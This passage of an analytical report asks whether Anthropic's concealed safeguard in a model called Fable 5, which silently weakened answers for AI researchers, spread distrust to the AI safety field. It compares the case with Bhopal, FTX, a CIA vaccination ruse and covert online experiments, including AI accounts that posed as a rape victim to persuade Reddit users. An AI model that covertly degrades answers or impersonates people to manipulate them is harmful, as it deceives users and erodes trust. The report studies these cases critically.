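
The best evidence from the Fable 5 case is what critics said after Anthropic made the safeguard visible. In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, Nathan Lambert wrote that he had lost more trust over the silent manipulation than he would have over restricted access. He expected the new filters to make more mistakes at first and was willing to tolerate them. He was still "very sad" that he could no longer use the latest models for his research, and thought Anthropic should have offered unrestricted access to academics and nonprofit researchers whose identity it could check.

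Others were less patient with the visible filters. One reader of that essay, who works on language models for genomes, would not try Fable 5. Notifying users could not have resolved the complaints about blocked biology questions, which Anthropic later addressed by retraining the classifier.

Disclosure seems to have removed the most damaging accusation, that nobody could trust an answer, but not the complaints about access and false positives. The first of these mattered more to Lambert. His reaction may not be typical, because people who write essays about AI policy probably care more about precedent than customers who just want working code do.

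GPT-4o's supporters would have been harder to satisfy. Wu's figures imply that even if OpenAI had disclosed everything promptly, at least two-fifths of the posts that made a demand would not have had it met. The difference makes sense because a researcher who sees a notice can take the task to another model, while someone attached to GPT-4o already knows it is going away and isn't helped much by knowing the date.

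A fairly simple experiment could measure how much each one reduces trust. Researchers would give three groups the same task. The first would get a full answer, the second a weakened answer with a notice, and the third the same weakened answer without a notice, but would be told afterward that it had been weakened. The drop in trust from the first group to the second would measure the effect of the restriction, and any further drop in the third would measure the effect of concealing it. If trust in the company were 10 points lower in the second group than in the first, and 30 points lower in the third, concealment would account for two-thirds of the total drop. Asking the same questions about safety researchers at universities and nonprofits would show whether either effect extended beyond the company.

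Without such a study, the two disputes support only a rough judgement. A notice prevents much of the anger that comes from feeling deceived if it appears on the affected answer and describes the real scope of the policy. OpenAI announced its router in advance, but the announcement did not appear on affected answers or describe the policy's real scope. A notice does little for people who think the restriction is unjustified or who cannot get what they need elsewhere, and it may increase complaints by making false positives visible.

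The remaining anger is still easier for a company to deal with, because the company can correct a filter that users know has misfired. A person who suspects secret interference may not believe the company's denials, as Anthropic found with the sabotage accusations of November 2026.

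## Whether blame for one company spreads to a whole field

Dean Ball predicted in June that the hidden safeguard would make people doubt both Anthropic and AI safety as a cause. That would be spillover, because the doubt would extend to people at universities and nonprofits, who didn't design the safeguard. Researchers have measured spillover among chemical companies, in a Swedish financial scandal and in experiments on AI. It is common but doesn't always happen, and sometimes those not involved benefit.

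### Why people judge by category

Outsiders can rarely see how a particular organisation behaves, so they judge it partly by others of the same kind. The economist Jean Tirole built a theory of collective reputation on this idea in 1996, and Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), apply similar reasoning to whole industries. They describe an industry's reputation as a "reputation commons", which all its firms share and any one of them can damage.

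Judging by category can be quite reasonable. Imagine a voter who knows almost nothing about AI safety organisations. The voter thinks it equally likely that 10% of them mislead the public and that 50% do, which makes the expected share 30%. Then the voter learns that one of them, as far as the voter knows a typical one, has misled people. That discovery is five times as likely if the true share is 50%, so the chance that it is 50% rises from one half to

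0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 0.83.

The expected share rises from 30% to about 43%, so the voter has more reason to distrust all the other organisations, even though none of them has done anything.

A person would learn nothing about the other organisations from one more case if they already knew that the share was exactly 30%, or if they put the culprit in a different category, such as companies with a product to sell. The voter's weakest assumption is that the culprit was typical, because organisations get into the news for behaving unusually badly.

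Blame is especially likely to spread when a technology is unfamiliar. Barnett and King cite the psychologists Paul Slovic and Elke Weber, who observed that a train crash can kill many people without causing much wider alarm, because people think they understand trains. A small incident at a nuclear waste site may cause far more alarm if people take it as a sign of worse to come. For most people, a secretly weakened language model is probably more like the waste site incident than the train crash.

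Spillover can also harm innocent companies without anyone thinking worse of them. The US government could not work out which firms had filled certain toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee for the clean-up. A legislator who respects an AI laboratory might still vote for a rule that burdens it, because writing one rule for everybody is easier.

### Chemical companies after Bhopal

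On 3 December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The company's chairman, Warren Anderson, said, "This is not a Carbide issue. This is an industry issue." He had an obvious motive for sharing the blame, but other chemical companies also feared that it would spread to them.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), report that favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Bhopal was only the best known of several events in that decade. The industry's own polls found that only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. Those neighbours presumably knew something about the plant itself, so they had less need to judge it by the industry's reputation.

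Barnett and King used share prices to measure how far the harm spread. They studied 92 accidents at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, leaving out Bhopal because it was so extreme. For five days after each accident, they compared the share price of other firms with chemical operations, 735 in all, with the price expected from the movement of the whole market.

An average accident, which injured three or four employees, cost the company responsible about 1.4% of its share value. Other firms with a plant in the same narrow line of business lost about 0.15%, and a further 0.83% if an employee died in the accident. These are averages, and the losses changed greatly over time. In the table, the figures for firms in other lines of business are calculated from the study's published coefficients.

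| Period | Firms with a plant in the same line of business | Chemical firms in other lines of business |
|---|---|---|
| **Before Bhopal** | Lost about 0.3% | Gained about 0.6% |
| **After Bhopal, before the industry adopted a code of conduct** | Lost about 1.1% | Lost about 0.2% |
| **After the code** | Almost no change | Gained about 0.9% |

Firms in the same line of business did almost one percentage point worse than other chemical firms, although the model assumes that this gap was the same in every period. Bhopal also seems to have led investors to see later, much smaller accidents as evidence about the industry rather than as one firm's bad luck.

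In two of the three periods, shares in chemical firms in other lines of business rose. Investors may have expected these firms to benefit from a competitor's trouble or thought them safer by comparison. But Barnett and King were not testing for gains, and the rise might reflect something else about those shares.

Share prices reflect what investors expect a firm to earn, so they measure trust only indirectly. An investor who admires a company will still sell if new regulation is likely to cost it money. Accidents also explain only 1% to 2% of the movement in these prices in the study's models, so the estimates describe an average tendency and cannot predict what would happen to a particular firm.

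### A code that protected reputations

The chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a code with ten principles and more than 100 recommended management practices, in October 1989. Companies assessed their own progress, and no outsider had to check it. By the time King and Lenox wrote, the association had not expelled any company for falling short. The companies gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions of dollars on advertising.

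Barnett and King found that accidents did less harm to other firms after the code began, mainly when the accident happened at a company that had joined. Members were no better protected than non-members when some other company had an accident. Membership therefore limited how far the damage from a firm's own accidents spread, which benefited the whole industry. This pattern makes it less likely that the harm shrank because investors were forgetting about Bhopal. They also tested the time since Bhopal directly and found that it added little to the explanation.

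But the code does not seem to have made its members cleaner. King and Lenox examined 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's reported emissions by how toxic the chemicals were, then compared the total with what they expected for a plant of that size and type.

Companies that joined Responsible Care were dirtier than comparable companies before they joined, and afterwards they improved no faster than non-members. In some analyses they improved more slowly, though that difference was no longer significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies. The industry as a whole, members included, cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. The code also covered more than emissions, so it might have improved emergency planning, for instance, which these figures don't measure.

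Together, the two studies suggest that an industry can reduce spillover without improving its conduct much. Barnett and King think openness reduced the spillover, because people who had already heard about a plant's risks and precautions learned less from an accident and were less alarmed by it. They quote a city manager who toured an Exxon plant and said he no longer had the fears he once did. But they did not measure how much the companies told people.

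King and Lenox suggest that a badge shared by good and bad companies may act as what they call a smoke screen, making it harder for outsiders to identify the bad ones. AI companies that sign a joint safety pledge could get the same protection. Researchers outside the companies would then be lending their credibility to firms whose conduct they cannot check.

The industry later tightened the programme. An industry representative told the Duke Chronicle that the industry had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox played a direct role in the reform.

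### When customers can go elsewhere

Customers, like investors, can punish innocent firms. *Undeserved Loss*, a 2009 study by the management scholars Jonsson, Greve and Fujiwara-Greve, found that after a scandal at Skandia, a Swedish financial company, organisations that had done nothing wrong also lost legitimacy. Greve adds in *The Skandia Scandal*, a short account of the research, that each mention of the scandal caused customers to withdraw money from Skandia itself, which took three years to recover.

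Greve offers two explanations for the effect of repeated mentions. Each report may have reached people who had not yet heard, or it may have worn out the patience of people who had. If the first is right, the sabotage accusations of November 2026 harmed Anthropic mainly by reaching a new audience. If the second is right, many developers' memories of June made the accusations more harmful.

A scandal can also send customers to competitors, which makes the net effect on rivals hard to predict. Barnett and King describe earlier research on product recalls in which the harm to rivals outweighed any gain from new customers. When one drug company recalled a product, the shares of 50 rivals fell by 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that issued the recall.

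Both effects are possible in AI. A developer who distrusts Claude can use another company's model, but people may also suspect other companies of having hidden safeguards. A nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities has no rival chatbot to sell, so it gains no customers when people leave Anthropic. It might still gain credibility by criticising the company in public.

### From one AI to all AIs

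The studies of firms can't show what people think, but experiments come closer. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) tested whether people judge a whole group by one member's bad behaviour, and whether they do so more readily when the member is an AI.

In the first experiment, 720 American adults read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant downloaded malicious software to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. Its coworkers' work suffered, and many of them were scolded. In the other version, the assistant downloaded ordinary software and nothing went wrong. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants then rated how likely the assistant was to do various immoral things, and how likely chatbot or human assistants in general were to do them.

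The second experiment had 684 participants and used a similar story. This time the assistant had a name, Ezal, and participants rated all AIs and all humans. The table shows how much higher the ratings were among people who read the immoral version.

| Wrongdoer | Group | Increase for the wrongdoer | Increase for the group | Group's increase as a share of the wrongdoer's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot assistant** | Chatbot assistants | 1.90 | 1.19 | 63% |
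| **Human assistant** | Human assistants | 2.63 | 0.82 | 31% |
| **Ezal, an AI** | All AIs | 2.79 | 1.10 | 39% |
| **Ezal, a human** | All humans | 2.88 | 0.10 | 3% |

One chatbot's misconduct made people think considerably worse of chatbots in general, and giving the AI a name did not stop blame from spreading to all AIs. When a human misbehaved, blame spread to others in the same job but not to humans in general. The difference between chatbot and human assistants was not statistically significant in the first experiment, so the evidence for the double standard in the paper's title comes from the second.

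Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as similar to one another but know from experience how varied humans are. That is plausible, but the second experiment differed from the first in several ways. The assistant had a name, the groups were far broader, and every participant rated both humans and AIs. Any of these could have contributed to the result.

The row about human assistants is probably the most relevant to the safety field, because safety researchers are people who share a line of work and outsiders know few of them. The experiment suggests that misconduct by one safety researcher could make people somewhat more suspicious of the rest. It is less clear that misconduct by a company would do so, since Anthropic employs safety researchers but is not one. Manoli and colleagues also mention studies in which people blamed service robots less than the firms that used them. People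 who dislike a hidden safeguard may similarly blame Anthropic without blaming the safety field.

The experiments measured people's reactions minutes after they read a short invented story. They don't show how long the suspicion lasts, or whether people remain suspicious after meeting a member of the group who behaves well.

### FTX and effective altruism

The closest precedent for the safety field is the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the best-known supporters of effective altruism, a movement that also funds AI safety work. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later. The case is a strong test of whether a scandal around one person can discredit a whole movement.

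Most Americans, however, had no opinion of effective altruism for the collapse to damage. About one in five told the polling firm YouGov that they knew of it, but *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* describes surveys that also checked whether people really recognised the term. Those checks lowered the estimate to 3%, and a stricter test lowered it to about 1%. Polling between May 2022 and October 2023 gave no sign of a dramatic rise in awareness, even though the collapse had been major news.

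YouGov also found that people were overwhelmingly positive about effective altruism after the collapse. But if most of the people who claimed to know the movement didn't actually know it, their approval is weak evidence that its reputation survived. Some may have approved because the name sounded pleasant.

A small loss of goodwill would also be very hard to detect. The research group Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults in early 2025 for Pulse, its project tracking opinions on charitable causes. If 3% of such a sample know about effective altruism, that is about 170 people. A percentage based on 170 people has a margin of error of roughly 7.5 points, so a 5-point drop in favourable opinion could easily go unnoticed.

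The effect was clearer among the movement's own members. Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* reports that by December 2022, the month after the collapse, their satisfaction with the community had fallen by a small but significant amount. About half of respondents said the crisis had given them concerns about the movement's central organisations, their leaders, or the community and its norms.

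Members also rated their satisfaction from 1 to 10 in regular surveys. *EA Survey 2022* reports an average of 7.26 in 2020 and 6.95 among those who answered after the collapse. The fall of 0.31 was small compared with the differences between members, at less than a fifth of a standard deviation.

*Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Jamie E and Sleegers, 2024) found that satisfaction had fallen further, from 6.99 shortly after the collapse to 6.77 around the end of 2023. Trust in three leading organisations was also slightly lower, although for one of them, the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the change could have been zero. In the same survey, by Rethink Priorities, 46% of members wanted the community to change more than it already had because of FTX, while 26% disagreed, and 41% thought the movement lacked leadership, while 22% did not.

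These surveys could understate the damage, because people who left the movement in disgust had little reason to answer them. They could also overstate it if unhappy members were especially keen to respond. The further decline in 2023 may have had causes other than FTX.

Some of this was not spillover. A member who thought less of the movement's leaders for promoting Bankman-Fried was blaming them for their own judgement. Similarly, after Fable 5, a safety researcher who had defended the hidden safeguard, or had told people for years that Anthropic could be trusted, might lose credibility for those statements. Spillover would be a loss of credibility for researchers who had made no such statements.

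FTX also shows why surveys of the general public may miss the damage that matters most. The people who reacted strongly were those who knew the movement, and their confidence affected who stayed, volunteered and gave money. Few Americans use Claude, and probably even fewer outside the industry have heard about a safeguard in one version of it. If the episode hurt the safety field, the harm is more likely to appear among AI engineers who might have joined it and officials who rely on its advice.

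### How to measure spillover from Fable 5

Testing Ball's prediction would require data on how much people trusted safety researchers before and after June 2026. Pew ran a survey at roughly the right time, in late June, but asked about AI in daily life. The angry comments from AI researchers show what they thought of Anthropic, and some suggest that the critics distinguished the company from the cause of AI safety. Nathan Lambert, for example, accused Anthropic of being "anti-safety". But a few quotations are not enough to establish whether researchers in general came to think less of the field, and the later sabotage accusations were also about Anthropic's products.

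Pollsters could test this by interviewing the same people before and after a scandal. Both times, they would ask whether people trusted AI safety researchers at universities and nonprofits. The second time, they would also ask whether people had heard of the scandal. Suppose the answers came out like this.

| | Trusted safety researchers before | Trusted them after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Heard of the scandal** | 50% | 42% | −8 points |
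| **Had not heard of it** | 50% | 48% | −2 points |

Trust fell by two points even among people who had not heard of the scandal, presumably for other reasons. If those reasons affected both groups equally, they also account for two of the eight points in the first group. The rest is the estimated effect of the scandal:

(42 − 50) − (48 − 50) = −6 points.

The estimate applies only to people who had heard about the scandal. If they made up a tenth of the population, the scandal would have lowered average trust across the whole population by 0.6 points, which an ordinary poll could not detect.

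The six points could still be wrong, mainly because people who hear about an AI scandal follow technology news more than others do. In June 2026 they would also have read that a government order had taken Fable 5 offline. If that news alone would have lowered their trust by five points, the scandal would be responsible for only three of the eight, but the table would look the same. Asking about trust several times before the scandal would help by showing whether trust in the two groups had been moving together.

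People also misreport what they have heard, as the surveys on effective altruism showed. If half of those who claimed to know about the scandal had never heard of it, and their trust fell by two points like everyone else's, then trust among the other half must have fallen by 14 points for the group to average eight. The effect on people who really knew would be 12 points, twice the estimate of six. A follow-up question about what the company had done would identify many of the mistaken claims.

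The scandal might still have affected some people who had not heard of it, for instance if a colleague who had heard began to speak scornfully about AI safety. Part of the two-point fall in the second group would then be spillover, and subtracting the full two points would make the estimate too small.

The six points could also be due to chance. If 400 people had heard and 1,600 had not, and the two rounds were independent samples, the margin of error would be nearly eight points either way. Interviewing the same people twice usually narrows the margin, because most people's answers don't change much in a few weeks.

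Finally, a fall in trust might have nothing to do with safety research in particular. Someone who has just read about a dishonest company may trust all experts less. In their second experiment, Manoli and colleagues asked every participant about both humans and AIs, which let them check whether a bad AI had put people in a suspicious mood. A survey on Fable 5 could ask about trust in AI companies, safety researchers and an unrelated profession, such as civil engineers. If trust in civil engineers fell just as far, the scandal would probably have made people more suspicious in general. If trust fell steeply for AI companies, slightly for safety researchers and not at all for civil engineers, that would be much better evidence that blame had spread from the company to the field.

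## Deception and lost trust in vaccination, online research and content moderation

Nobody measured trust in AI safety researchers before and after June 2026. In Pakistan, economists could compare children's vaccinations before and after a newspaper exposed a sham vaccination drive in 2011, because surveys were already recording them. Social media moderation and covert research on internet users have also caused scandals, but there is much less data on the damage. People still disagree about whether the moderation involved any deception.

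### A vaccination drive with a hidden purpose

In the summer of 2010, the CIA received intelligence that Osama bin Laden might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It wanted proof before the United States sent troops into a partner country. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2021) describes how the agency planned to use a vaccination campaign as cover to obtain DNA from children in the compound and compare it with that of bin Laden's sister, who had died in Boston that year.

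The CIA recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, who hired junior health workers without telling them the real purpose of the vaccination campaign. Pakistan's health authorities knew nothing about the operation. In March 2011 the team began giving children hepatitis B vaccine in a poor part of Abbottabad, and a few weeks later it moved to the rich suburb where Osama bin Laden's compound stood. An American official said that Afridi got into the compound but obtained no DNA from the family (Schone, 2011, *CIA Ran Fake Vaccine Program to Target Osama Bin Laden*), but Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann consider the outcome unclear.

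American forces killed bin Laden in May, and the Guardian revealed the ruse on 11 July. Afridi later received a 33-year prison sentence.

The Pakistani Taliban had long claimed that polio vaccination was a plot to sterilise Muslims. *Polio Travel Restrictions* reports that religious propaganda caused a rise in refusals among Pashtuns from about 2005. The ruse confirmed only the rumour that vaccinators might be spies, but it probably made the other rumours more believable. In June 2012 a Taliban religious edict named Afridi as a reason to suspect polio workers.

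### The fall in vaccination

Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann used a household survey with records for 18,795 children born between January 2010 and July 2012. They counted a child as vaccinated only if the interviewer saw the dose recorded on the child's vaccination card, because parents' memories are unreliable.

They compared children by date of birth and by district. Most Pakistani children who get the polio vaccine receive their first dose within three months of birth. Parents of children born after July 2011 therefore decided whether to vaccinate after the news broke, while most parents of children born much earlier that year had already decided. They measured how receptive each district was to the Taliban's message by the 2008 vote share of an alliance of Islamist parties with close ties to the Taliban.

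The method is the same kind of subtraction as in the imagined survey about Fable 5, but with many districts and birth months at once:

*V* = β(*Post* × *I*) + district effect + birth-month effect + other controls

*V* is 1 if the child is vaccinated and 0 if not. *Post* is 1 for children born after the disclosure and 0 for those born well before it. *I* is the district's support for Islamist parties, measured in standard deviations. The district effect removes lasting differences between places, and the birth-month effect removes changes that affected the whole country. β measures how much further vaccination fell for each additional standard deviation of Islamist support. The study used similar methods for the other outcomes in the table.

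| Outcome | Change for each standard deviation of Islamist support |
|---|---|
| **First dose of polio vaccine** | −5.8 percentage points |
| **First dose of vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus** | −5.4 points |
| **First dose of measles vaccine** | −5.4 points |
| **Polio cases per district per year** | +0.83, nearly double the average |
| **Births with a traditional attendant** | +3.8 points |

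For individual vaccines, the declines amount to 12% to 20% of the average vaccination rate. In the version they published in 2022, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann report that vaccination fell by 23% to 39% in districts near the top of the range of Islamist support, relative to districts near the bottom.

The drive had used hepatitis B vaccine, but parents also turned away from other vaccines and from doctors. In the more Islamist districts, parents with ill children became less likely to consult formal medical workers and more likely to try spiritualists or homeopaths. Polio vaccination fell by about three percentage points more for girls than for boys, as one would expect if some parents believed the sterilisation rumour, which was often about girls.

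The estimates assume that vaccination would have followed the same path in all districts if the disclosure had not happened. The differences between districts showed no trend among children born too early for the news to affect their vaccination, which supports this assumption. The number of vaccination drives did not fall more in Islamist districts, so parents' choices probably explain the decline better than a shortage of vaccinators. The figures for polio cases are less reliable because they cover only four years and the study had no monthly data for 2011.

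This method can't detect a fall in vaccination that was equal across all districts, because the birth-month effect would absorb it. But the raw vaccination rates barely changed in the quarter of districts with the least Islamist support. Nationwide news of a real deception seems to have done little harm where few people sympathised with the Taliban.

The decline was also larger where more people ignored or distrusted the mainstream media, which had covered the ruse thoroughly but generally supported vaccines. This suggests the damage depended heavily on who told parents about the ruse and what else they said. But the data on media habits come from a 2013 survey, and the scandal could have affected people's answers. The study also can't show how well the Taliban's campaign would have worked without a true story.

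### Attacks on health workers and the American pledge

Militants murdered nine polio workers in Pakistan in December 2012, and the death toll was nearing 20 when *Why We Must Provide Better Support for Pakistan's Female Frontline Health Workers* appeared in 2013. Many of the country's vaccinators are women from the government's Lady Health Worker programme, who go door to door.

Badizadegan and Thompson (2025), in *Collateral damage from violent incidents*, searched registries and news reports for attacks on polio vaccination worldwide and found 362 incidents between 1998 and 2024, with 359 deaths and 358 injuries. Pakistan had 69% of these casualties. The worst year was 2014, with 64 deaths, and 2024 had the second-highest number of incidents. They report substantial increases in Pakistan after the ruse, but they did not test what caused the attacks.

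There were other causes. In an email to the New York Times in May 2014, a spokesperson for the CIA (2014) pointed out that militants had attacked aid workers in Pakistan for years before the raid on bin Laden's compound. The agency had an interest in saying so, but vaccinators did face other opposition. *Eradication and Current Status of Poliomyelitis in Pakistan* reports that militants in the Swat region also targeted health workers for promoting contraception. It also reports that tribal leaders in North Waziristan banned polio vaccination from June 2012, which left children there unprotected regardless of their parents' views.

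The protests in the United States came mostly from people who work in health and aid. In 2012 an alliance of 200 American aid groups wrote to the head of the CIA, linking the ruse to Pakistan's polio crisis, according to KFF Health News' *InterAction Sends Letter To CIA Head Protesting Use Of Vaccination Plot*. The deans of twelve public health schools wrote to President Obama in January 2013. The White House took sixteen months to answer, according to Summers and Morrison's *Fake CIA Vaccine Campaign*.

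The response was a pledge that the CIA would not use vaccination programmes or their workers in its operations anywhere in the world, or seek DNA obtained through them. The agency's director had adopted the policy in August 2013, but the public did not learn of it until May 2014, so it could not have reassured any parents during those nine months. Common Dreams (2014) noted that neither the CIA nor the White House apologised.

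In its email, the CIA said that publicising the policy would help "to dispel one canard" that militants used to justify attacks. A canard is a false rumour, but the CIA had used a vaccination campaign as cover in Abbottabad. The pledge covers only vaccination, so it does not rule out using other medical or aid work as cover. Nobody outside the government can easily check whether the agency is keeping the pledge.

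Vaccination had begun to recover more than a year before the CIA adopted its policy. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann found smaller effects among children born after mid-2012. From about that time, vaccination teams worked with local religious leaders and carried books and videos of religious rulings in favour of vaccines. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann suggest these efforts as one possible explanation for the recovery but do not test it.

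Distrust lasted longer in some places. *Eradicating polio in Pakistan* cites a survey in which 25% of residents of the tribal areas on the Afghan border trusted vaccinators, compared with 61% in areas with little conflict. In November 2026, suspected militants killed two police officers guarding polio workers (ABC News, *Suspected militants kill 2 police officers guarding polio workers in Pakistan*, 2026). Militant groups there still repeat the sterilisation rumour, which is older than the ruse, so the CIA is not to blame for all the later violence.

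Like the Pakistan case, the hidden safeguard in Fable 5 gave true evidence to people who already suspected that a benevolent-sounding activity served someone else's interests. Critics were calling AI safety a cover for control before June 2026, just as the Taliban were attacking vaccination before 2011. In Pakistan, the harm was concentrated where people were already receptive to such a message. If AI follows the same pattern, trust will have fallen most among people who were already suspicious.

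The two cases differ greatly, however. The CIA was an outsider that used health workers as cover, while Anthropic employs safety researchers and wrote the policy itself. A closer parallel would be a company that secretly used a nonprofit's safety tests to spy on its competitors. The vaccine given to the children in Abbottabad was also safe, as far as anyone knows, whereas the AI researchers were to receive worse answers. Lost trust can also do more harm with vaccines, because a child who misses a polio vaccine may be paralysed for life, while a researcher who gives up on Claude can use another model.

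### Experiments on people who did not know

Researchers have also deceived the public directly, or at least studied people without asking them. In January 2012 Facebook altered what 689,003 people saw in their News Feed, the page showing friends' posts. The study appeared as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014).

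Facebook ran a one-week experiment to test whether emotions spread between people who never meet. It hid some posts with positive words from one group and some posts with negative words from another. Each time a user loaded the feed, each of these posts had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user. Control groups had a similar share of posts hidden at random. Software identified the emotional words, so the researchers did not read anyone's posts. Users could still find the hidden posts on their friends' own pages.

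People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words, but only by 0.1 percentage points, or about one word in a thousand. Their use of negative words rose by 0.04 points, or one word in 2,500. The sample was so large that chance could not easily explain even these tiny effects. Nobody showed that the experiment had made any particular user unhappy, and word counts are only a rough guide to mood.

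The study caused a public outcry anyway. It had counted users' acceptance of Facebook's general data policy when they joined as informed consent. Cornell University, where two of the three researchers worked, had decided that its ethics rules for research on people did not apply because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. In an *Editorial Expression of Concern* (Verma, 2014), the journal's editor explained that a private company did not have to follow the federal rules on consent. He did not withdraw the paper, but he was concerned that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles behind those rules.

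Facebook constantly chose what to show people and tested changes to those choices. Users heard about this test, and got angry, because the researchers published it. A company could conclude that it should ask permission next time, or that it should stop publishing. AI companies face the same choice after the reaction to Anthropic's system card.

Facebook responded by tightening its internal review of research. Other researchers also faced harder questions. In *The ethics and editorial challenges of internet-based research* (2014), a group of journal editors wrote that the outcry had drawn attention to issues they had been dealing with for some time, such as whether a study needed an ethics committee's approval and how much participants knew. The scrutiny burdened researchers, but it may also have protected internet users.

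The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit was more closely related to AI safety, because it studied whether AI can manipulate people. From November 2024 to March 2025, the university's researchers used AI-run accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a forum with millions of members. People post an opinion there, invite others to change it, and give a "delta" to anyone who succeeds, which gave the researchers a ready-made measure of persuasion.

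The researchers compared several kinds of AI comment. Some responded only to the post. Others came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. A third kind was personalised to the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model guessed from their Reddit history. The researchers reported in a draft paper that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones. The study did not randomly assign posts to human commenters, so its comparison between AI and people is weaker than its comparison between the kinds of AI comment.

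The researchers told the forum's moderators only after finishing the experiment, and the moderators told the members in April 2025. Some of the AI accounts had posed as people with relevant experience, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The forum's rules required people to disclose AI-written comments. Reddit threatened legal action.

The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to tell participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter review. The researchers defended the study as important for protecting people from AI manipulation, but decided not to publish it.

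The researchers also argued that they could not have tested persuasion realistically if members had known about the experiment. This is partly true, because people may be more careful when they know they are talking to a persuasive machine. But Sabour and colleagues studied a similar danger with people who had agreed to take part in a study, and OpenAI had tested its models on posts from the same forum without posting the replies. These designs are less realistic, but they don't leave Reddit users wondering whether a stranger's account of being raped came from a machine.

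The Zurich case is a stronger warning for the safety field than Facebook's because the researchers were studying a danger of AI, so an outsider could reasonably see them as safety researchers. The conduct at issue was also their own. A forum member who came to distrust research on AI manipulation would be judging it partly by how these researchers did theirs. Nobody has measured how many members reacted that way.

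### Do people object to experiments themselves?

The anger at both studies might have had less to do with secrecy than with a general dislike of experiments on people. Meyer and colleagues (2019), in *Policy evaluation by randomized trials may provoke greater objections than implementing them*, tested this in 16 studies that had 5,873 participants and covered nine areas of life, including health care.

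In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety steps that prevent infections. The director could print the steps on doctors' badges or on posters in patients' rooms. Participants mostly accepted using either method for every patient. They were more likely to object if the director randomly assigned patients to the two methods to find out which worked better, even though each patient would get a method that people had accepted.

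If this result is right, a company could anger people by testing two reasonable safeguards on different users, even if imposing either one on everybody would have angered no one. In the Nautilus article *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*, Meyer argues that avoiding experiments leaves more power with executives, who have no special ability to guess what works. Another explanation in the article for the aversion is that "experiment" and "random" sound bad in everyday speech.

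The finding has been challenged several times. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, reported that correcting a statistical problem removed the effect in the seven scenarios they tested. In their own research, people had disliked an experiment no more than the worse of the two policies in it.

An invented example shows how that could look like a dislike of experiments. Suppose half the participants rate the badges 5 out of 5 and the posters 2, and the other half do the opposite. Each policy then has an average of

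(5 + 2) / 2 = 3.5.

If everyone gives the experiment a 2 because it might use the policy they dislike, its average rating is well below the averages for both policies, even though nobody rated it below the policy they like least. To rule this out, researchers have to ask the same people to rate both policies and the experiment.

Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Is randomization repugnant?*, ran five preregistered studies and found that people often disapproved of an experiment even though they approved of both policies in it. Mazar and colleagues later ran one direct replication of the original work and six studies with altered scenarios, and concluded that the effect was neither general nor robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that the direct replication had succeeded and that the altered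 versions differed from the original in several ways, such as asking six questions about each hospital instead of one. This aversion therefore seems real in at least some settings, but how widely it applies is still disputed.

The research cannot fully explain the two scandals. Many people would object to a company hiding their friends' good news, or to a machine posing as a rape victim, even if no one was running an experiment. The research is more relevant to ordinary product tests, where each version would be acceptable by itself. Disclosing such a test might draw more objections, so a company should not assume that every complaint is about deception.

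### Content moderation as "censorship"

Before the 2020 American election, four research groups formed the Election Integrity Partnership to track false claims about voting. The Stanford Internet Observatory and the University of Washington led the work. Researchers could report posts that seemed to break a social media platform's rules, and the platform decided what to do. In its 2021 final report, the partnership said that platforms had labelled, removed or restricted about a third of the links it reported.

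Critics came to describe this as government censorship through universities, and some facts lent support to that view. The idea for the partnership came from students who had interned at the federal agency responsible for election security, and state and local election officials could send reports to the partnership. A user whose post disappeared would usually not have known that a university team had flagged it.

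Some of the accusations were wrong. In 2023 critics claimed that the partnership had got nearly 22 million tweets labelled as misinformation. That figure came from the partnership's own report, which counted all the tweets about the false stories it studied, mostly for analysis after the event. The partnership had flagged fewer than 5,000 links to platforms. Because it published its work openly, opponents could misread it, much as people later circulated Anthropic's outdated system card as evidence about newer models.

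The platforms were less open with the public than the researchers, who announced the partnership and published their methods and results. Company records that Elon Musk released after buying Twitter showed that the company had limited the spread of some accounts' posts without telling the account holders. This hidden change had a protective purpose, which makes it fairly similar to the Fable 5 safeguard. But the researchers received a large share of the anger, although they had not designed it.

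In June 2024, the US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Murthy v. Missouri* that the people suing the government lacked standing because they had not shown that officials caused the platforms to restrict their posts. The Court did not decide whether officials had violated anyone's right to free speech, so each side could keep its view of what had happened.

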